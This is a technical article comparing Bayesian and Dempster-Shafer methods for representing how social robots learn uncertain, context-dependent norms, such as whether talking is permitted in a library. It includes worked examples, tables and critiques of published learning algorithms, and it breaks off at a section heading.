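# How social robots represent and act on uncertain, context-dependent norms: Bayesian and Dempster-Shafer methods

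## Uncertain contexts, uncertain norms and two ways to measure them

A social robot works among people and interacts with them directly. It may guide visitors round a building, fetch things in a home or carry messages in an office. To be accepted, it has to follow social norms, the rules of behaviour that members of a community expect one another to follow. Most of these rules are unwritten and many change from room to room, so a robot often has to act without being sure what people expect of it. Researchers have two main ways to represent that uncertainty. One uses probabilities, which the robot revises by Bayes' rule as evidence comes in. The other uses the belief intervals of Dempster-Shafer theory, a framework for weighing evidence that Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s.

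*Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts*, by Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle, describes an agent that moves through a library towards a boardroom and, near the threshold, cannot tell which of the two it is in. Among the people whose judgements the paper uses, the endorsement rate for talking (the share who treated it as permitted) was 100% in the boardroom and 42% in the library. For walking about, it was 32% in the boardroom and 91% in the library. A robot with a message to deliver aloud that confused the two rooms might speak in the library, where most people would not accept it, or needlessly stay silent in the boardroom and fail to deliver the message.

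Context uncertainty is doubt about what kind of room the robot is in, and a better look at the furniture would reduce it. The robot may also know that it is in the library but not whether this library lets people speak at the front desk. This is norm uncertainty. Asking the librarian might reduce it, but looking at the furniture will not.

*Mechanical Conscience* (2026), a mathematical proposal for machines that restrain their own conduct, lists the applicable norm and the context as separate sources of uncertainty. It then combines them into one number, one minus the probability of the most likely verdict on an action (such as admissible or inadmissible), and adds a penalty that grows with that number. This sensibly makes a machine more cautious when uncertainty is high. But the robot in the doorway also has to decide whether to look around or ask someone, and a single number for all its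 uncertainty gives it no basis for choosing.

Current AI models can mostly follow a norm when it is stated and the setting is known. In *LUDIUS*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had vision-language models control a simulated household robot through a week of family life. In one part of the benchmark, set during Seollal, the Korean Lunar New Year, the models are given the family's customs. Six of the seven leading commercial models passed between 77% and 87% of those episodes, while the much older GPT-4o passed 37%. To check that the models were following the stated customs and not prior knowledge, Kim and colleagues reversed the norms in 11 episodes, for example by having children served before elders. In 56 of the 57 cases where a model had passed under the original norm, it also passed under the reversed one. The robot in the doorway, however, has not been told the rule and does not know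 which room's rules to look up.

### Norms, deontic status and context

Malle, Austerweil and colleagues (2021), in *Cognitive Properties of Norm Representations*, define a norm as an instruction to do or not do something in a particular context, provided that enough members of the community follow it and demand that others follow it too. The demand distinguishes a norm, such as queueing for coffee, from a habit. Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019), in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, give the example of putting milk in coffee, which many people do but don't require of each other.

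A permission is not a demand, so on a strict reading of this definition it would not count as a norm. Work on robots usually counts it anyway, because a robot needs to know what it may do as well as what it must do. A norm in the wider sense is then a community's demand or permission concerning an action in a context. Sarathy, Scheutz and colleagues (2017), in *Mental Representations and Computational Modeling of Context-Specific Human Norm Systems*, write it as a rule of the form

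C₁, …, Cₙ ⇒ D(A)

where the Cs are conditions that make up the context, A is an action or state, and D is one of three operators: obligatory, forbidden or permissible. Which of the three holds is the action's deontic status. There is one trap in the vocabulary. Anything obligatory is also permitted, so "obligatory" and "permitted" overlap. When the statuses have to exclude one another, as they will below, the middle one must mean optional: permitted but not required.

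Context is harder to define. Thompson, Candon and Vázquez (2025), in *The Social Context of Human-Robot Interactions*, found 58 papers in the field that rely on the phrase "social context", only four of which define it. Two of those four reduce it to the positions and movements of nearby agents. Their own definition covers every attribute of the people, robots and surroundings, and of the relations between them, that influences an interaction. That is useful for planning a study but too broad here, since even a robot's colour would be part of the context if it affected anyone. For questions about norms, a context is the kind of place or situation that determines which norms apply. Malle and colleagues list the time of day, the type of event, who is present in what role, and the agent's own role among the things that can determine the context. A boardroom during a meeting and the same boardroom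 at night, with only a cleaner in it, may well be two contexts.

The strength of a norm is also easy to mistake for uncertainty. In *Graded Representations of Norm Strength*, Malle reports four studies in which people consistently ranked expressions of prohibition from weakest to strongest as "frowned upon", "unacceptable" and "forbidden". They ranked prescriptions in the same way, from "called for" through "expected" to "required". A robot can be quite certain both that a norm exists and that it is weak.

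The other is disagreement within the community, which the 42% figure for talking in the library reflects. If the robot interviewed every patron, it would know the endorsement rate exactly, but the patrons would be just as divided.

Strength and agreement can also diverge. Malle and colleagues note that when norms are changing, people may still strongly demand a behavior while fewer of them do it. Nearly everyone may comply with a mild norm if doing so benefits them.

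All of these quantities can be written as numbers between 0 and 1, so they are easy to confuse. Suppose a robot's memory holds the value 0.5 for speaking in the library. This might be the probability that speaking is permitted there, or the share of patrons who accept it. On a scale that Malle and colleagues propose, from 0 (prohibited) to 1 (prescribed), 0.5 would mean that speaking is optional, with no uncertainty implied. The same paper mentions a proposal to represent how widely people follow a norm as a confidence interval around the norm's estimated strength. That is compact, but it doesn't distinguish disagreement within the community from the robot's own lack of information.

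Norms can also be vague, because their words may fit a case only to a degree. Assadi and Inverardi (2026), in *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, consider a care robot that should not open the curtains while its user is undressed. They give each kind of garment a degree between 0 and 1, such as 1 for a dress, 0.4 for a T-shirt and 0.1 for a hat or a pair of socks, and treat the user as dressed above a threshold such as 0.8. A robot that could see every garment perfectly would still need these degrees, because they measure how well a case fits a word. Probabilities and belief intervals are tools for missing information, but whether a whisper counts as "talking" is a question of vagueness that more looking or asking would not settle.

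### How far human norms depend on context

If the same norms held everywhere, context uncertainty would be harmless. Sarathy and colleagues report two experiments that measure how far they differ.

In the generation experiment, 100 people recruited online each looked at photographs of four everyday scenes, from a set of eight that included a library, a boardroom, a jogging path and a beach. They had 60 seconds per picture to type whatever one is allowed to do there; other participants typed what one is not allowed to do, or is supposed to do. People agreed a good deal on the central permissions. For the library, 84% wrote "reading", and for the jogging path, 87% wrote "running". The lists for different scenes hardly overlapped, and only 5 of the 56 top permitted actions (seven per scene) appeared in more than one scene.

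In the detection experiment, 360 people saw the same pictures and judged 14 actions for each, one at a time. In the permission condition, seven actions came from the scene's own list of most-mentioned permissions. The experimenters imported the other seven from other scenes' lists, leaving out physically implausible actions. People accepted 97.2% of a scene's own actions and 66.1% of the imported ones. The gap varied a lot by scene. For the library scene, they accepted 99% of its own actions and 43% of imported ones, compared with 99% and 75% for the jogging path.

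The typed lists suggest that each context has a norm set almost to itself, but the yes-or-no judgements suggest that roughly two thirds of what is allowed in one context is also allowed in another. The judgements are the better guide for a robot, because people typing under time pressure list what is typical of a library, and much that is untypical is still allowed there. In a fuller analysis of the two tasks, Malle and colleagues also conclude that true context specificity may be lower than the generated lists imply.

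They also found that how much norms vary by context depends on the type of norm. People said yes to 95% of a scene's own prescriptions and 51% of imported ones. For prohibitions the gap was much smaller, 83% against 68%. Only about half of the top ten prohibitions were unique to one scene, compared with 87.5% of the prescriptions. The data do not quite show that a robot unsure of its context can rely on the prohibitions, because part of the small gap comes from people being bad at telling a scene's own prohibitions from imported ones. The study also covered only eight scenes, which were chosen to be distinct. Similar scenes, such as eight restaurants, would presumably share more of their norms than a cave and a boardroom do.

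So a robot that applied the library's permissions in the boardroom would be right more often than not, but wrong often enough to need a way to estimate which room it is in.

### Bayes' rule

The probabilistic way starts from a list of hypotheses and gives each a number, with the numbers summing to 1. The number a hypothesis has before a piece of evidence arrives is its prior. The likelihood is the probability of seeing that evidence if the hypothesis were true. Bayes' rule multiplies the two and rescales:

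P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

The result, P(H | E), is the posterior, the probability of the hypothesis H once the evidence E is in.

The numbers in this doorway example are invented. The robot has just come from the bookshelves, so it starts with a prior of 0.7 for the library and 0.3 for the boardroom. Its camera then detects a long table with people sitting round it, which a robot would see 80% of the time in a boardroom and 10% of the time in a library.

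- Boardroom: 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24
- Library: 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07

The two products sum to 0.31, which is P(E), the overall probability of seeing such a table. Dividing each product by P(E) gives a posterior of 0.77 for the boardroom and 0.23 for the library. This one observation has reversed the robot's estimate. If the robot now hears someone presenting quarterly figures, it uses this posterior as the prior for the next update.

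The same rule works for uncertainty about norms. The hypotheses are now "speaking is permitted here" and "speaking is forbidden here", and the evidence is what people in the room do and say.

### Mass, belief and plausibility

Dempster-Shafer theory also starts from a list of possible answers to a question, exactly one of which is correct. This list is called the frame of discernment. For the question "What is the status of speaking aloud in this boardroom?", the frame has three members: obligatory, optional and forbidden.

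What distinguishes the theory is the next step. The robot may give weight to a set of answers without dividing it among the members of the set. This weight is the mass, written m. As *Reasoning with random sets* (2024) sets out the definitions, the empty set gets no mass and the masses of all the other sets sum to 1. Suppose a caretaker tells the robot that it can talk in there. This speaks against "forbidden", but it leaves open whether the robot merely may speak or, having a message for the meeting, has to. Suppose also that there is a faded "quiet please" sign near the door, which may belong to the library. Taking everything together, the robot might settle on these masses (invented again):

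- {obligatory, optional}: 0.6
- {forbidden}: 0.1
- {obligatory, optional, forbidden}: 0.3

The last 0.3 sits on the whole frame. It supports no answer over any other, and stands for evidence the robot does not have.

Two totals follow for any proposition A. Its belief adds up all the mass that supports it, and its plausibility adds up all the mass that does not contradict it:

Bel(A) = sum of m(B) over all sets B contained in A

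Pl(A) = 1 − Bel(not A)

Let A be "speaking is permitted", which covers both obligatory and optional. Only the first mass lies wholly inside A, so the belief is 0.6. The mass against A is 0.1, so the plausibility is 0.9. The belief interval runs from belief to plausibility, so for A it is [0.6, 0.9]. For "forbidden" it is [0.1, 0.4]. For "optional" alone it is [0, 0.9], because nothing the robot has learned supports optional over obligatory and very little counts against optional.

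A single probability distribution could not leave that last question open, because it would have to give "obligatory" and "optional" a definite number each. If the caretaker's remark were equally likely under both, Bayes' rule would raise both in the same proportion, and the ratio between them would stay at its prior value. When all the mass lies on single answers, belief and plausibility are equal, and the interval shrinks to an ordinary probability.

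Sarathy and colleagues attach such an interval to each norm, and their algorithm for learning the intervals from data builds on this notation. Their examples for a library include [0.9, 1] for "being quiet is obligatory", [0, 0.3] for "talking is obligatory" and [0.3, 0.6] for "talking is forbidden". They explain that the centre of an interval shows how far the norm holds and the width shows how much evidence there is. They mistakenly call the second interval tight and the third wider, although both are 0.3 wide and so leave 0.3 of the mass uncommitted. For "talking is obligatory", the remaining 0.7 all counts against the norm, while for "talking is forbidden", 0.3 counts in favour and 0.4 against. An interval near the middle of the scale can therefore come from conflicting evidence, so it helps to work out the mass on each side before interpreting the interval as ignorance.

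### What a probability of 0.5 leaves out

The usual argument for intervals compares two coins. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes one coin that is known to be fair and has landed heads in about half of a hundred tosses, and another of unknown bias that nobody has tossed. A person asked for the probability of heads would say 0.5 for both, but a good deal of evidence supports the first answer, while the second has no evidence behind it and rests only on symmetry. Philosophers call this the difference between the balance of the evidence and its weight.

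The library has the same problem. Suppose one robot has asked 100 patrons whether it may speak and 50 said yes, while another robot has asked nobody. If each stores only the probability that the next patron would say yes, both store 0.5. Belief intervals distinguish the two cases. Complete ignorance gives [0, 1], with all the mass on the whole frame, while ample and evenly balanced evidence gives [0.5, 0.5], or very close to it if the robot reserves a little mass for the patrons it has not met. The width of the interval, 1 − Bel(A) − Bel(not A), is the share of mass committed to neither side, and it is zero for any single probability.

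It does not follow that probabilities cannot mark the distinction. A Bayesian robot can treat the endorsement rate itself as the unknown and spread its probability over all the values the rate might have. If it begins by treating every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, the two versions look like this:

| What the robot has learned | Probability that the next patron says yes | Belief interval | Distribution over the endorsement rate |
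|---|---|---|---|
| 50 of 100 patrons said yes | 0.5 | about [0.5, 0.5] | narrow peak at 0.5, standard deviation 0.05 |
| Nothing | 0.5 | [0, 1] | flat from 0 to 1, standard deviation 0.29 |

The even starting point is itself an assumption, and the two schools still disagree about whether a robot is justified in making it. Given a starting point, though, the distribution separates the cases as clearly as the interval does. It also separates disagreement among patrons from the robot's own uncertainty. The position of the peak shows how divided the patrons are, and its width shows how well the robot knows that. Whether a belief interval describes disagreement or uncertainty depends on how the proposition is worded. If the proposition is "a patron picked at random would accept it", [0.5, 0.5] means that the community is split. If it is "this library has a rule against it", the same interval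 means that the robot has equally strong evidence on both sides.

Width is also an imperfect measure of how much evidence there is. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one witness reports that a coin favours heads and an equally reliable witness reports that it favours tails. The range of probabilities that one might reasonably hold is still wide, even after this evidence has come in.

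The encyclopedia entry also objects that the Bayesian reply doesn't justify many people's preference for betting on the coin they know to be fair. The other coin's distribution is more spread out, but the expected winnings are the same. The same problem arises if the robot must decide immediately whether to speak. Both rows of the table give it a probability of 0.5, so if it chooses by expected cost, it will make the same choice in both. The distributions matter when it has time to ask one more person. After 100 answers, another yes would move its estimate from 0.5 to 0.505. If it has asked nobody, the first yes would move it from 0.5 to 0.67.

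## Learning norms as belief intervals

In two 2017 papers, Sarathy, Scheutz, Malle and colleagues presented a notation for norms with belief intervals and an algorithm that learns the intervals from people's judgements. Other researchers have since used the algorithm to learn conventions of polite speech and adapted the notation for a physical robot.

### Norms with intervals attached

In their paper on the library and the boardroom, Sarathy and colleagues write an uncertain norm as

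D_C^[α, β] A

This adds the belief interval [α, β] to the rule form given earlier and makes the context C an index on the operator D. "Permitted in the library" and "permitted in the boardroom" are therefore different operators, and talking has a separate interval under each. With the interval [1, 1] the norm is an ordinary one that carries no uncertainty. They illustrate the notation with five library norms, three of which appeared earlier. They chose the intervals by hand:

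| Norm in the library | Interval | Belief for | Belief against | Uncommitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Being quiet is obligatory | [0.9, 1] | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Reading is permitted | [0.8, 0.95] | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Yelling is forbidden | [0.9, 1] | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Talking is obligatory | [0, 0.3] | 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Talking is forbidden | [0.3, 0.6] | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

The learning method groups norms that share a context and an operator into a norm frame. The prohibitions on yelling and talking in the library form one norm frame, and the permission to read belongs to another. (Despite the name, a norm frame is not a frame of discernment.) This keeps each learning problem small, but it treats deontic statuses as unrelated. The robot learns "talking is permitted" and "talking is forbidden" from separate data, and nothing in the algorithm prevents it from assigning a belief of 0.6 to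 both. That could not happen on the frame {obligatory, optional, forbidden}, where any mass on "forbidden" counts against "permitted".

The evidence comes from sources such as a patron, a librarian or a sign by the door. For each norm in the frame, a source supplies an endorsement of 1 (the norm holds), 0 (it doesn't) or ε (unknown). If the robot sees a student reading, it records a 1 for "reading is permitted". Each source also has a weight that reflects its reliability or expertise. A data instance consists of a source, its endorsements and its weight.

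Behaviour is rather one-sided evidence about permissions. A robot that only watched people would collect many 1s and hardly any 0s, because people mostly avoid what they think is forbidden. It also couldn't record a 0 just because nobody is singing, since that doesn't show that singing is forbidden. The 0s have to come from signs, reprimands or direct questions. This problem doesn't arise in either 2017 paper, because the data are yes-or-no answers from the detection experiment.

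### The algorithm, line by line

The algorithm treats each complete set of answers as one hypothesis. With three actions (reading, talking and running), a patron who accepts only reading gives the string 100, and there are eight possible strings. The frame of discernment lists all of them, so for k norms it has 2^k members. "Talking is permitted" is the set of four strings with a 1 in the second position. The steps are then as follows:

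1. Set up the frame of 2^k strings and put all the mass on the whole frame (lines 3 and 4). Every norm starts at [0, 1].
2. Take the data instances one by one, and for each instance d go through the norms N in the norm frame (lines 5 and 6).
3. Choose a weight p1 for what the robot has already learned and a weight p2 for the new instance, with p1 + p2 = 1 (line 7).
4. Calculate the conditional belief and plausibility of the norm given the instance, Bel(N | d) and Pl(N | d) (lines 8 and 9).
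5. Mix old and new (lines 10 and 11):
   - Bel(N) becomes p1 × Bel(N) + p2 × Bel(N | d)
   - Pl(N) becomes p1 × Pl(N) + p2 × Pl(N | d)
6. After the last instance, return Bel(N) and Pl(N) as the α and β of each norm (lines 15 to 18).

The conditional values in step 4 come from Fagin and Halpern (2013), in *A New Approach to Updating Beliefs*. They treat a belief function as a set of bounds on many probability distributions at once, namely all those that keep every proposition between its belief and its plausibility. They condition each of these distributions in the usual way and take the lowest and highest results. The bounds turn out to have a simple form:

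Bel(A | B) = Bel(A and B) / [Bel(A and B) + Pl(B and not A)]

Pl(A | B) = Pl(A and B) / [Pl(A and B) + Bel(B and not A)]

Both are defined only if Bel(B) is above zero.

The rule is very cautious. In the earlier boardroom example, the masses were 0.6 on {obligatory, optional}, 0.1 on {forbidden} and 0.3 on the whole frame. If the robot learns for certain that nobody there is ever obliged to speak, B is {optional, forbidden}. The belief that speaking is optional becomes 0 / (0 + 0.4) = 0, and the plausibility becomes 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.9. The interval is still [0, 0.9] because the whole 0.6 might have belonged to "obligatory", and ruling that out would then leave nothing in favour of "optional". The older form of conditioning, which follows from Dempster's rule, would transfer the 0.6 to "optional" and give [0.6, 0.9].

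As printed, lines 8 and 9 do not specify whether the robot should condition its existing knowledge or the new evidence. It must condition the new evidence, because at the start all the mass is on the whole frame, so no single string has any belief and the formulas for conditioning existing knowledge are undefined. Wickramarathne (2017), in *Evidence Updating for Stream-Processing in Big-Data*, examines a scheme that conditions the old evidence and shows that a system which starts in complete ignorance remains ignorant whatever evidence it receives. The equations that Sarathy and colleagues give before the algorithm do condition the new evidence. This form of updating is known as the Conditional Update Equation, which Wen, Siddiqui and Williams (2020), in *Dempster-Shafer Theoretic Learning of Indirect Speech Act Comprehension Norms*, trace to Premaratne, Murthi and colleagues (2009), in *A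 Dempster-Shafer theoretic conditional approach to evidence updating*.

The algorithm also has no explicit parameter for a source's weight. Reliability has to enter at line 7, with a larger p2 for better sources. Lowering the mass on an unreliable patron's string would have no effect, because lines 8 and 9 condition on that same string and the discount cancels out. For example, if the patron said yes and the string had a mass of 0.5, with the other 0.5 on the whole frame, then Bel(N | d) = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0) = 1, just as for a fully reliable source. Setting p2 by reliability is similar to the "receptive" strategy Wickramarathne describes, which weights new evidence by the mass behind it. Line 7 is inside both loops, so the robot can set p2 separately for every source and every norm. In the published runs, Sarathy and colleagues weighted all participants equally.

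Computing with the frame of strings looks extremely demanding. The detection experiment had k = 14 actions per scene, which gives 2^14 = 16,384 strings. Mass can go to any set of strings, so a full table of masses would have 2^16,384 entries, a number with 4,933 digits. Polpitiya, Premaratne and colleagues (2017) report in *Efficient Computation of Belief Theoretic Conditionals* that this computing burden restricts Dempster-Shafer systems to small frames.

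For this algorithm, though, nearly all of that table would be empty. Thirty people who answer every question produce at most 30 different strings, so at most 31 sets, including the whole frame, ever have any mass. If a robot only has to produce the intervals, it doesn't need the strings, since lines 10 and 11 update each norm separately and 14 norms require just 28 numbers. Storing the strings would be worthwhile if the robot used them to learn which norms go together, for example that patrons who object to talking also object to yelling. Sarathy and colleagues say their data format can express such dependencies, but the algorithm returns only one interval per norm, and the dependencies can't be recovered from those intervals.

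### The width counts answers and ignores disagreement

The following derivation does not come from the papers, but it needs only lines 8 to 11. Suppose that every answer is a definite yes or no. After a yes, all the mass of the new evidence is on a string in which the norm holds, so Bel(N | d) and Pl(N | d) are both 1. After a no, both are 0. The update is then

- after a yes: [α, β] becomes [p1α + p2, p1β + p2]
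- after a no: [α, β] becomes [p1α, p1β]

Either way, the new width is p1 × (β − α). The interval starts with a width of 1, so after n answers with the same p1 its width is p1^n, whatever people said. Disagreement affects only where the interval lies. With p1 = 0.8, four patrons who all say yes and four who alternate between yes and no produce these intervals:

| Answers so far | All say yes | Yes, no, yes, no | Width in both cases |
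|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | [0, 1] | [0, 1] | 1 |
| 1 | [0.20, 1] | [0.20, 1] | 0.80 |
| 2 | [0.36, 1] | [0.16, 0.80] | 0.64 |
| 3 | [0.49, 1] | [0.33, 0.84] | 0.51 |
| 4 | [0.59, 1] | [0.26, 0.67] | 0.41 |

The 2017 papers are inconsistent about what the interval's width means. In several places, Sarathy and colleagues describe it as the amount of evidence, which agrees with the derivation. But both papers also attribute the uncertainty left at the end of a run to imperfect agreement among the participants.

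Their own results can decide between the two readings. In the library-and-boardroom paper, one simulated agent always knew which room it was in, and Sarathy and colleagues report the intervals that it learned. If a share r of people say yes and the answers are well mixed, the derivation predicts an interval of about [r(1 − w), r(1 − w) + w], where w is the width. With w = 0.37, the predictions and the published intervals compare as follows:

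| Permission | Share who said yes | Published interval | Predicted interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading in the library | 100% | [0.63, 1.0] | [0.63, 1.0] |
| Drinking in the boardroom | 72% | [0.44, 0.81] | [0.45, 0.82] |
| Talking in the library | 42% | [0.27, 0.64] | [0.26, 0.63] |
| Walking in the boardroom | 32% | [0.21, 0.57] | [0.20, 0.57] |

All ten intervals that this agent learned from data are between 0.36 and 0.38 wide, although agreement ranges from unanimity to a fairly even split, so disagreement does not explain the width. Sarathy and colleagues don't report p1 or p2, but a p1 of about 0.967 over 30 answers would give this width.

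Their statement that the centre of the interval corresponds to the endorsement rate also needs qualifying. The derivation shows that the centre lies between the endorsement rate and 0.5, and reaches the rate only as the width approaches zero. For example, everyone accepted reading in the library, yet the centre of its interval is about 0.82. A better estimate of the rate is α / (1 − w), the share of the committed mass that favours the norm. For talking in the library, this gives 0.27 / 0.63 = 0.43, and the true rate is 0.42.

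A constant p1 causes a further problem in long runs. Each new answer reduces the influence of earlier ones, so the estimate depends mainly on recent answers and never settles. Suppose the robot asks 300 people from an evenly divided community, with p1 = 0.967. The interval will be less than 0.0001 wide, but its position will vary from run to run with a standard deviation of about 0.065. The robot would appear almost certain of an estimate that could easily be 0.43 or 0.57.

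Raising p1 as evidence accumulates fixes the drift. Wickramarathne lists a "proportional" choice that sets p1 to n/(n + 1) at step n. The interval is then [y/(n + 1), (y + 1)/(n + 1)], where y is the number of people who have said yes. The order of the answers no longer matters. After 50 yeses in 100 answers, however, the interval is about 0.01 wide, while the corresponding Bayesian distribution over the endorsement rate has a standard deviation of 0.05, so the width can't be read as a margin of error.

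If a source answers "unknown" (ε) for a norm, the new evidence has the interval [0, 1], and mixing it in widens the old interval. If p1 stayed at 0.967, thirty patrons with no opinion would increase the interval's width from 0.37 to 0.77, and the robot would lose most of what it had learned about that norm. It can avoid this by setting p2 to zero for that norm at line 7.

### The library and the jogging path

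In *Mental Representations*, Sarathy and colleagues tested the algorithm on 30 participants' answers about a library and a jogging path. They picked six of the 14 actions for each context. Four actions (running, sitting, walking and washing hands) appeared in both, so the algorithm had to learn, for example, that running is unacceptable in the library but fine on the path. It processed each participant's answers once, in a fixed order, in a single run. The intervals started wide, narrowed with each participant and moved towards the share who had said yes, which the algorithm was never given.

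The run confirms that the update works as an estimator of endorsement rates. It is a weak test of context-specificity, because Sarathy and colleagues supplied the context with each data set and ran the algorithm on each separately. Nothing learned about running in the library could have affected the norm for the jogging path. The target averages came from the same participants who had provided the answers, so the run doesn't show how well the intervals would predict new people's judgements.

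They also made repeated passes through the same 30 participants in random order and got estimates very similar to those from single runs. Each pass multiplies the interval's width by p1^30. After ten passes with p1 = 0.967, the width would be almost zero, as if 300 people had answered. A robot that replays its memories to improve its estimates should therefore keep the width fixed during replay, or it will treat repetition as new evidence.

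### Learning what a polite request means

Sarathy returned to the topic in a two-page conference paper, *Learning Context-Sensitive Norms under Uncertainty* (2019). In 2020, Wen and colleagues applied the algorithm to indirect speech acts, utterances whose literal meaning differs from what the speaker intends. For example, a diner who says "I could use some noodles" is usually asking for them. The norms in this work have the form "if someone says u in context C, they intend i". They describe what people mean, not what is permitted or forbidden, but the learning problem is the same.

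They asked 163 people online to write what a speaker might mean by sentences such as "Can you get some noodles?" to find candidate meanings. They then tested 37 people in a laboratory, after online pilot tests had produced poor data. Each participant imagined two of four situations, which combined being a waiter or not with being in a restaurant or at a friend's house. For each of five sentences, participants selected all the interpretations they thought correct from a list of six.

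When "Can you get some noodles?" was said to a waiter, 84% of participants chose the interpretation "the speaker wants the hearer to get them some noodles", and the learned interval was [0.572, 0.840]. For "the speaker wants to order noodles from the hearer", 62% chose it and the interval was [0.453, 0.721]. The intervals for all six interpretations are 0.267 or 0.268 wide, which is consistent with a p1 of 0.965 and 37 answers. Wen and colleagues also point out that the number of data points determines the ignorance in each interval, so the derivation is supported by a second group's data and explanation.

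Wen and colleagues' figures also show that the order of answers affects the interval. Two interpretations each had the support of 43% of participants, but one interval was [0.343, 0.610] and the other [0.308, 0.576]. Two other interpretations are both listed with 27% support, but their intervals are [0.194, 0.461] and [0.024, 0.291]. Order can't explain a belief as low as 0.024, because the belief would have been about 0.11 even if all ten yeses had come first. The second 27% is probably a misprint for 2.7%, which would be one yes among 37 answers and would fit the interval.

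To choose which learned norms a robot should adopt, Wen and colleagues kept those whose interval had its centre above a threshold. At a threshold of 0.5 they kept 115 norms, and at 0.81 only six. Because the centre depends on the number of answers as well as on agreement, this rule favours general norms over specific ones. They had 74 answers for norms that ignored the situation, about 37 for norms that specified either the place or the hearer's role, and at most 20 for norms that specified both. At p1 = 0.965, a norm with 74 answers passes the 0.81 threshold if about 83% of people agree, while one with 37 answers needs 92%. Even 20 unanimous answers give an interval of [0.51, 1], whose centre is about 0.76, so norms that specified both place and role could not pass, and none of the six specifies both. Since norms depend so much on context, a robot would do better to check agreement, measured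 by α / (1 − w), separately from the amount of evidence, measured by w.

### Pepper asks what it may do

In *What am I allowed to do here?*, Ayub and Wagner (2020) used the interval notation on Pepper, a physical humanoid robot with a camera and a speech system. They drove it to 10 locations on the Penn State University campus: two each of bathrooms, classrooms, libraries, offices and kitchens. At each one, Pepper filmed its surroundings while turning its head. It then checked how close the images were to the stored averages of places it had already seen, and either named the type of place or announced that the type was new.

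Pepper was right about the type of place at four of the five locations whose type was new to it and four of the five whose type it had met before. Both figures are 80%, and one more mistake would have lowered either to 60%. These errors could not affect the norms, because the experimenter typed in the correct type of place before any questions about norms began.

Pepper then asked at most three yes-or-no questions about whether an action was permitted there. It picked the actions at random from a list of six: talking loudly, talking quietly, being quiet, listening, watching and walking. The three questions took about 10 seconds. The experimenter also typed the answers, based on the results of the 2017 papers, so Pepper was not learning from the people who used the rooms.

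The first answer about an action in a type of place set the interval to [1, 1] for yes or [0, 0] for no. This gives up the main benefit of intervals, because one person's answer is represented the same way as the same answer from a thousand people. With the 2017 update, one yes would have moved the interval from [0, 1] to [p2, 1]. If p2 is 0.2, the interval becomes [0.2, 1], which leaves the robot with good reason to ask again.

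Ayub and Wagner work through one example of a later answer but give no general formula. In the first library, the answer on talking quietly was no, and Pepper stored [0, 0]. In the second, the answer was yes, and the interval became [0, 0.5]. The 2017 update can't produce this result. Starting from [0, 0], a yes would lead to [p2, p2], because a definite answer never widens an interval. In Pepper's memory, a single answer has a width of 0 and two conflicting answers have a width of 0.5, so the width measures disagreement, and the robot appears most certain when it has the least evidence. Two robots using these different rules could not safely exchange intervals, even though the notation is identical.

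Most of the intervals in the published table of Pepper's norms express certainty but rest on a single answer. The table has intervals for 24 of the 30 combinations of action and type of place. Six of them come from conflicting answers, so each required at least two answers. Pepper could ask at most 30 questions, which leaves one answer for each of the other 18 intervals, all [0, 0] or [1, 1]. One of the six is the interval for being quiet in a library, [0.5, 1]. It implies that the experimenter said in one of the two libraries that the robot was not permitted to be quiet, assuming Pepper treated a no after a yes as the mirror image of the case above. If that had been the only answer, Pepper would have stored [0, 0], which expresses certainty that being quiet in a library is not permitted.

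The intervals could also have guided Pepper's questions. Because it chose them at random, it never asked about six of the 30 combinations. If it had kept [0, 1] for every norm it knew nothing about and asked about those first, three questions at each of two locations would have covered all six actions for every type of place.

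## Learning norms as probabilities

To learn a norm as a probability, a robot needs a model of how likely each observation would be if the norm held and if it didn't. When people answer yes or no to a direct question, the model is so simple that the robot only has to count the answers. When the robot learns from what people do, avoid and object to, the model also has to account for their goals and wishes, and Bayesian norm learners differ mainly in how they account for them.

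### Counting yes and no answers

The simplest Bayesian counterpart of a belief interval is the distribution over the endorsement rate introduced earlier. It is a Beta distribution, a curve whose shape depends on two positive numbers, a and b. Its height at a rate r is proportional to r^(a − 1) × (1 − r)^(b − 1). Setting a = b = 1 gives the flat starting curve.

If the true rate is r, the next patron says yes with probability r, so Bayes' rule multiplies the curve by r after a yes and by 1 − r after a no. In practice, the robot adds 1 to a for each yes and 1 to b for each no. Two quantities follow:

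mean = a / (a + b)

variance = ab / [(a + b)² × (a + b + 1)]

The mean is the probability that the next patron will say yes, and the standard deviation is the square root of the variance. For the two groups of four patrons in the earlier example, the results are:

| Answers so far | All say yes: mean | Standard deviation | Yes, no, yes, no: mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
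| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.19 |

Sarathy and colleagues' algorithm produced belief intervals of the same width, 0.41, for these two groups. The Beta distribution is narrower for the unanimous group, because four yeses in a row are unlikely unless the underlying rate of yes answers is high, while two yeses and two noes fit a broad range of rates. The gap is larger after 30 answers, when the standard deviation is 0.03 if everyone said yes and 0.09 if half did.

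The spread therefore depends on both the number of answers and how evenly they are split, so it doesn't measure either alone. Two yeses give a spread of 0.19, and so do two yeses and two noes. The robot has to use a + b − 2 to find how many yes-or-no answers it has received. An "unknown" changes neither a nor b, so patrons with no opinion do not erase what the robot has learned.

A robot can convert between a Beta distribution and a belief interval if it updates the interval with the "proportional" weights that Wickramarathne lists. After y yeses in n answers, the interval is then [y/(n + 1), (y + 1)/(n + 1)], and the robot can work out y and n from its two ends. The Beta mean, (y + 1)/(n + 2), always lies inside this interval. With a constant p1, the robot could not convert between the two, because the interval would depend on the order of the answers.

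An endorsement rate is different from a norm. Suppose the robot treats talking as permitted only if at least 95% of patrons accept it. After 30 yeses in a row, the mean estimate of the acceptance rate is 0.97, but the probability that the rate is at least 0.95 is 1 − 0.95³¹, or about 0.80. The methods below mostly assess whether a norm is in force, as the second calculation does.

### Odds against having no norm

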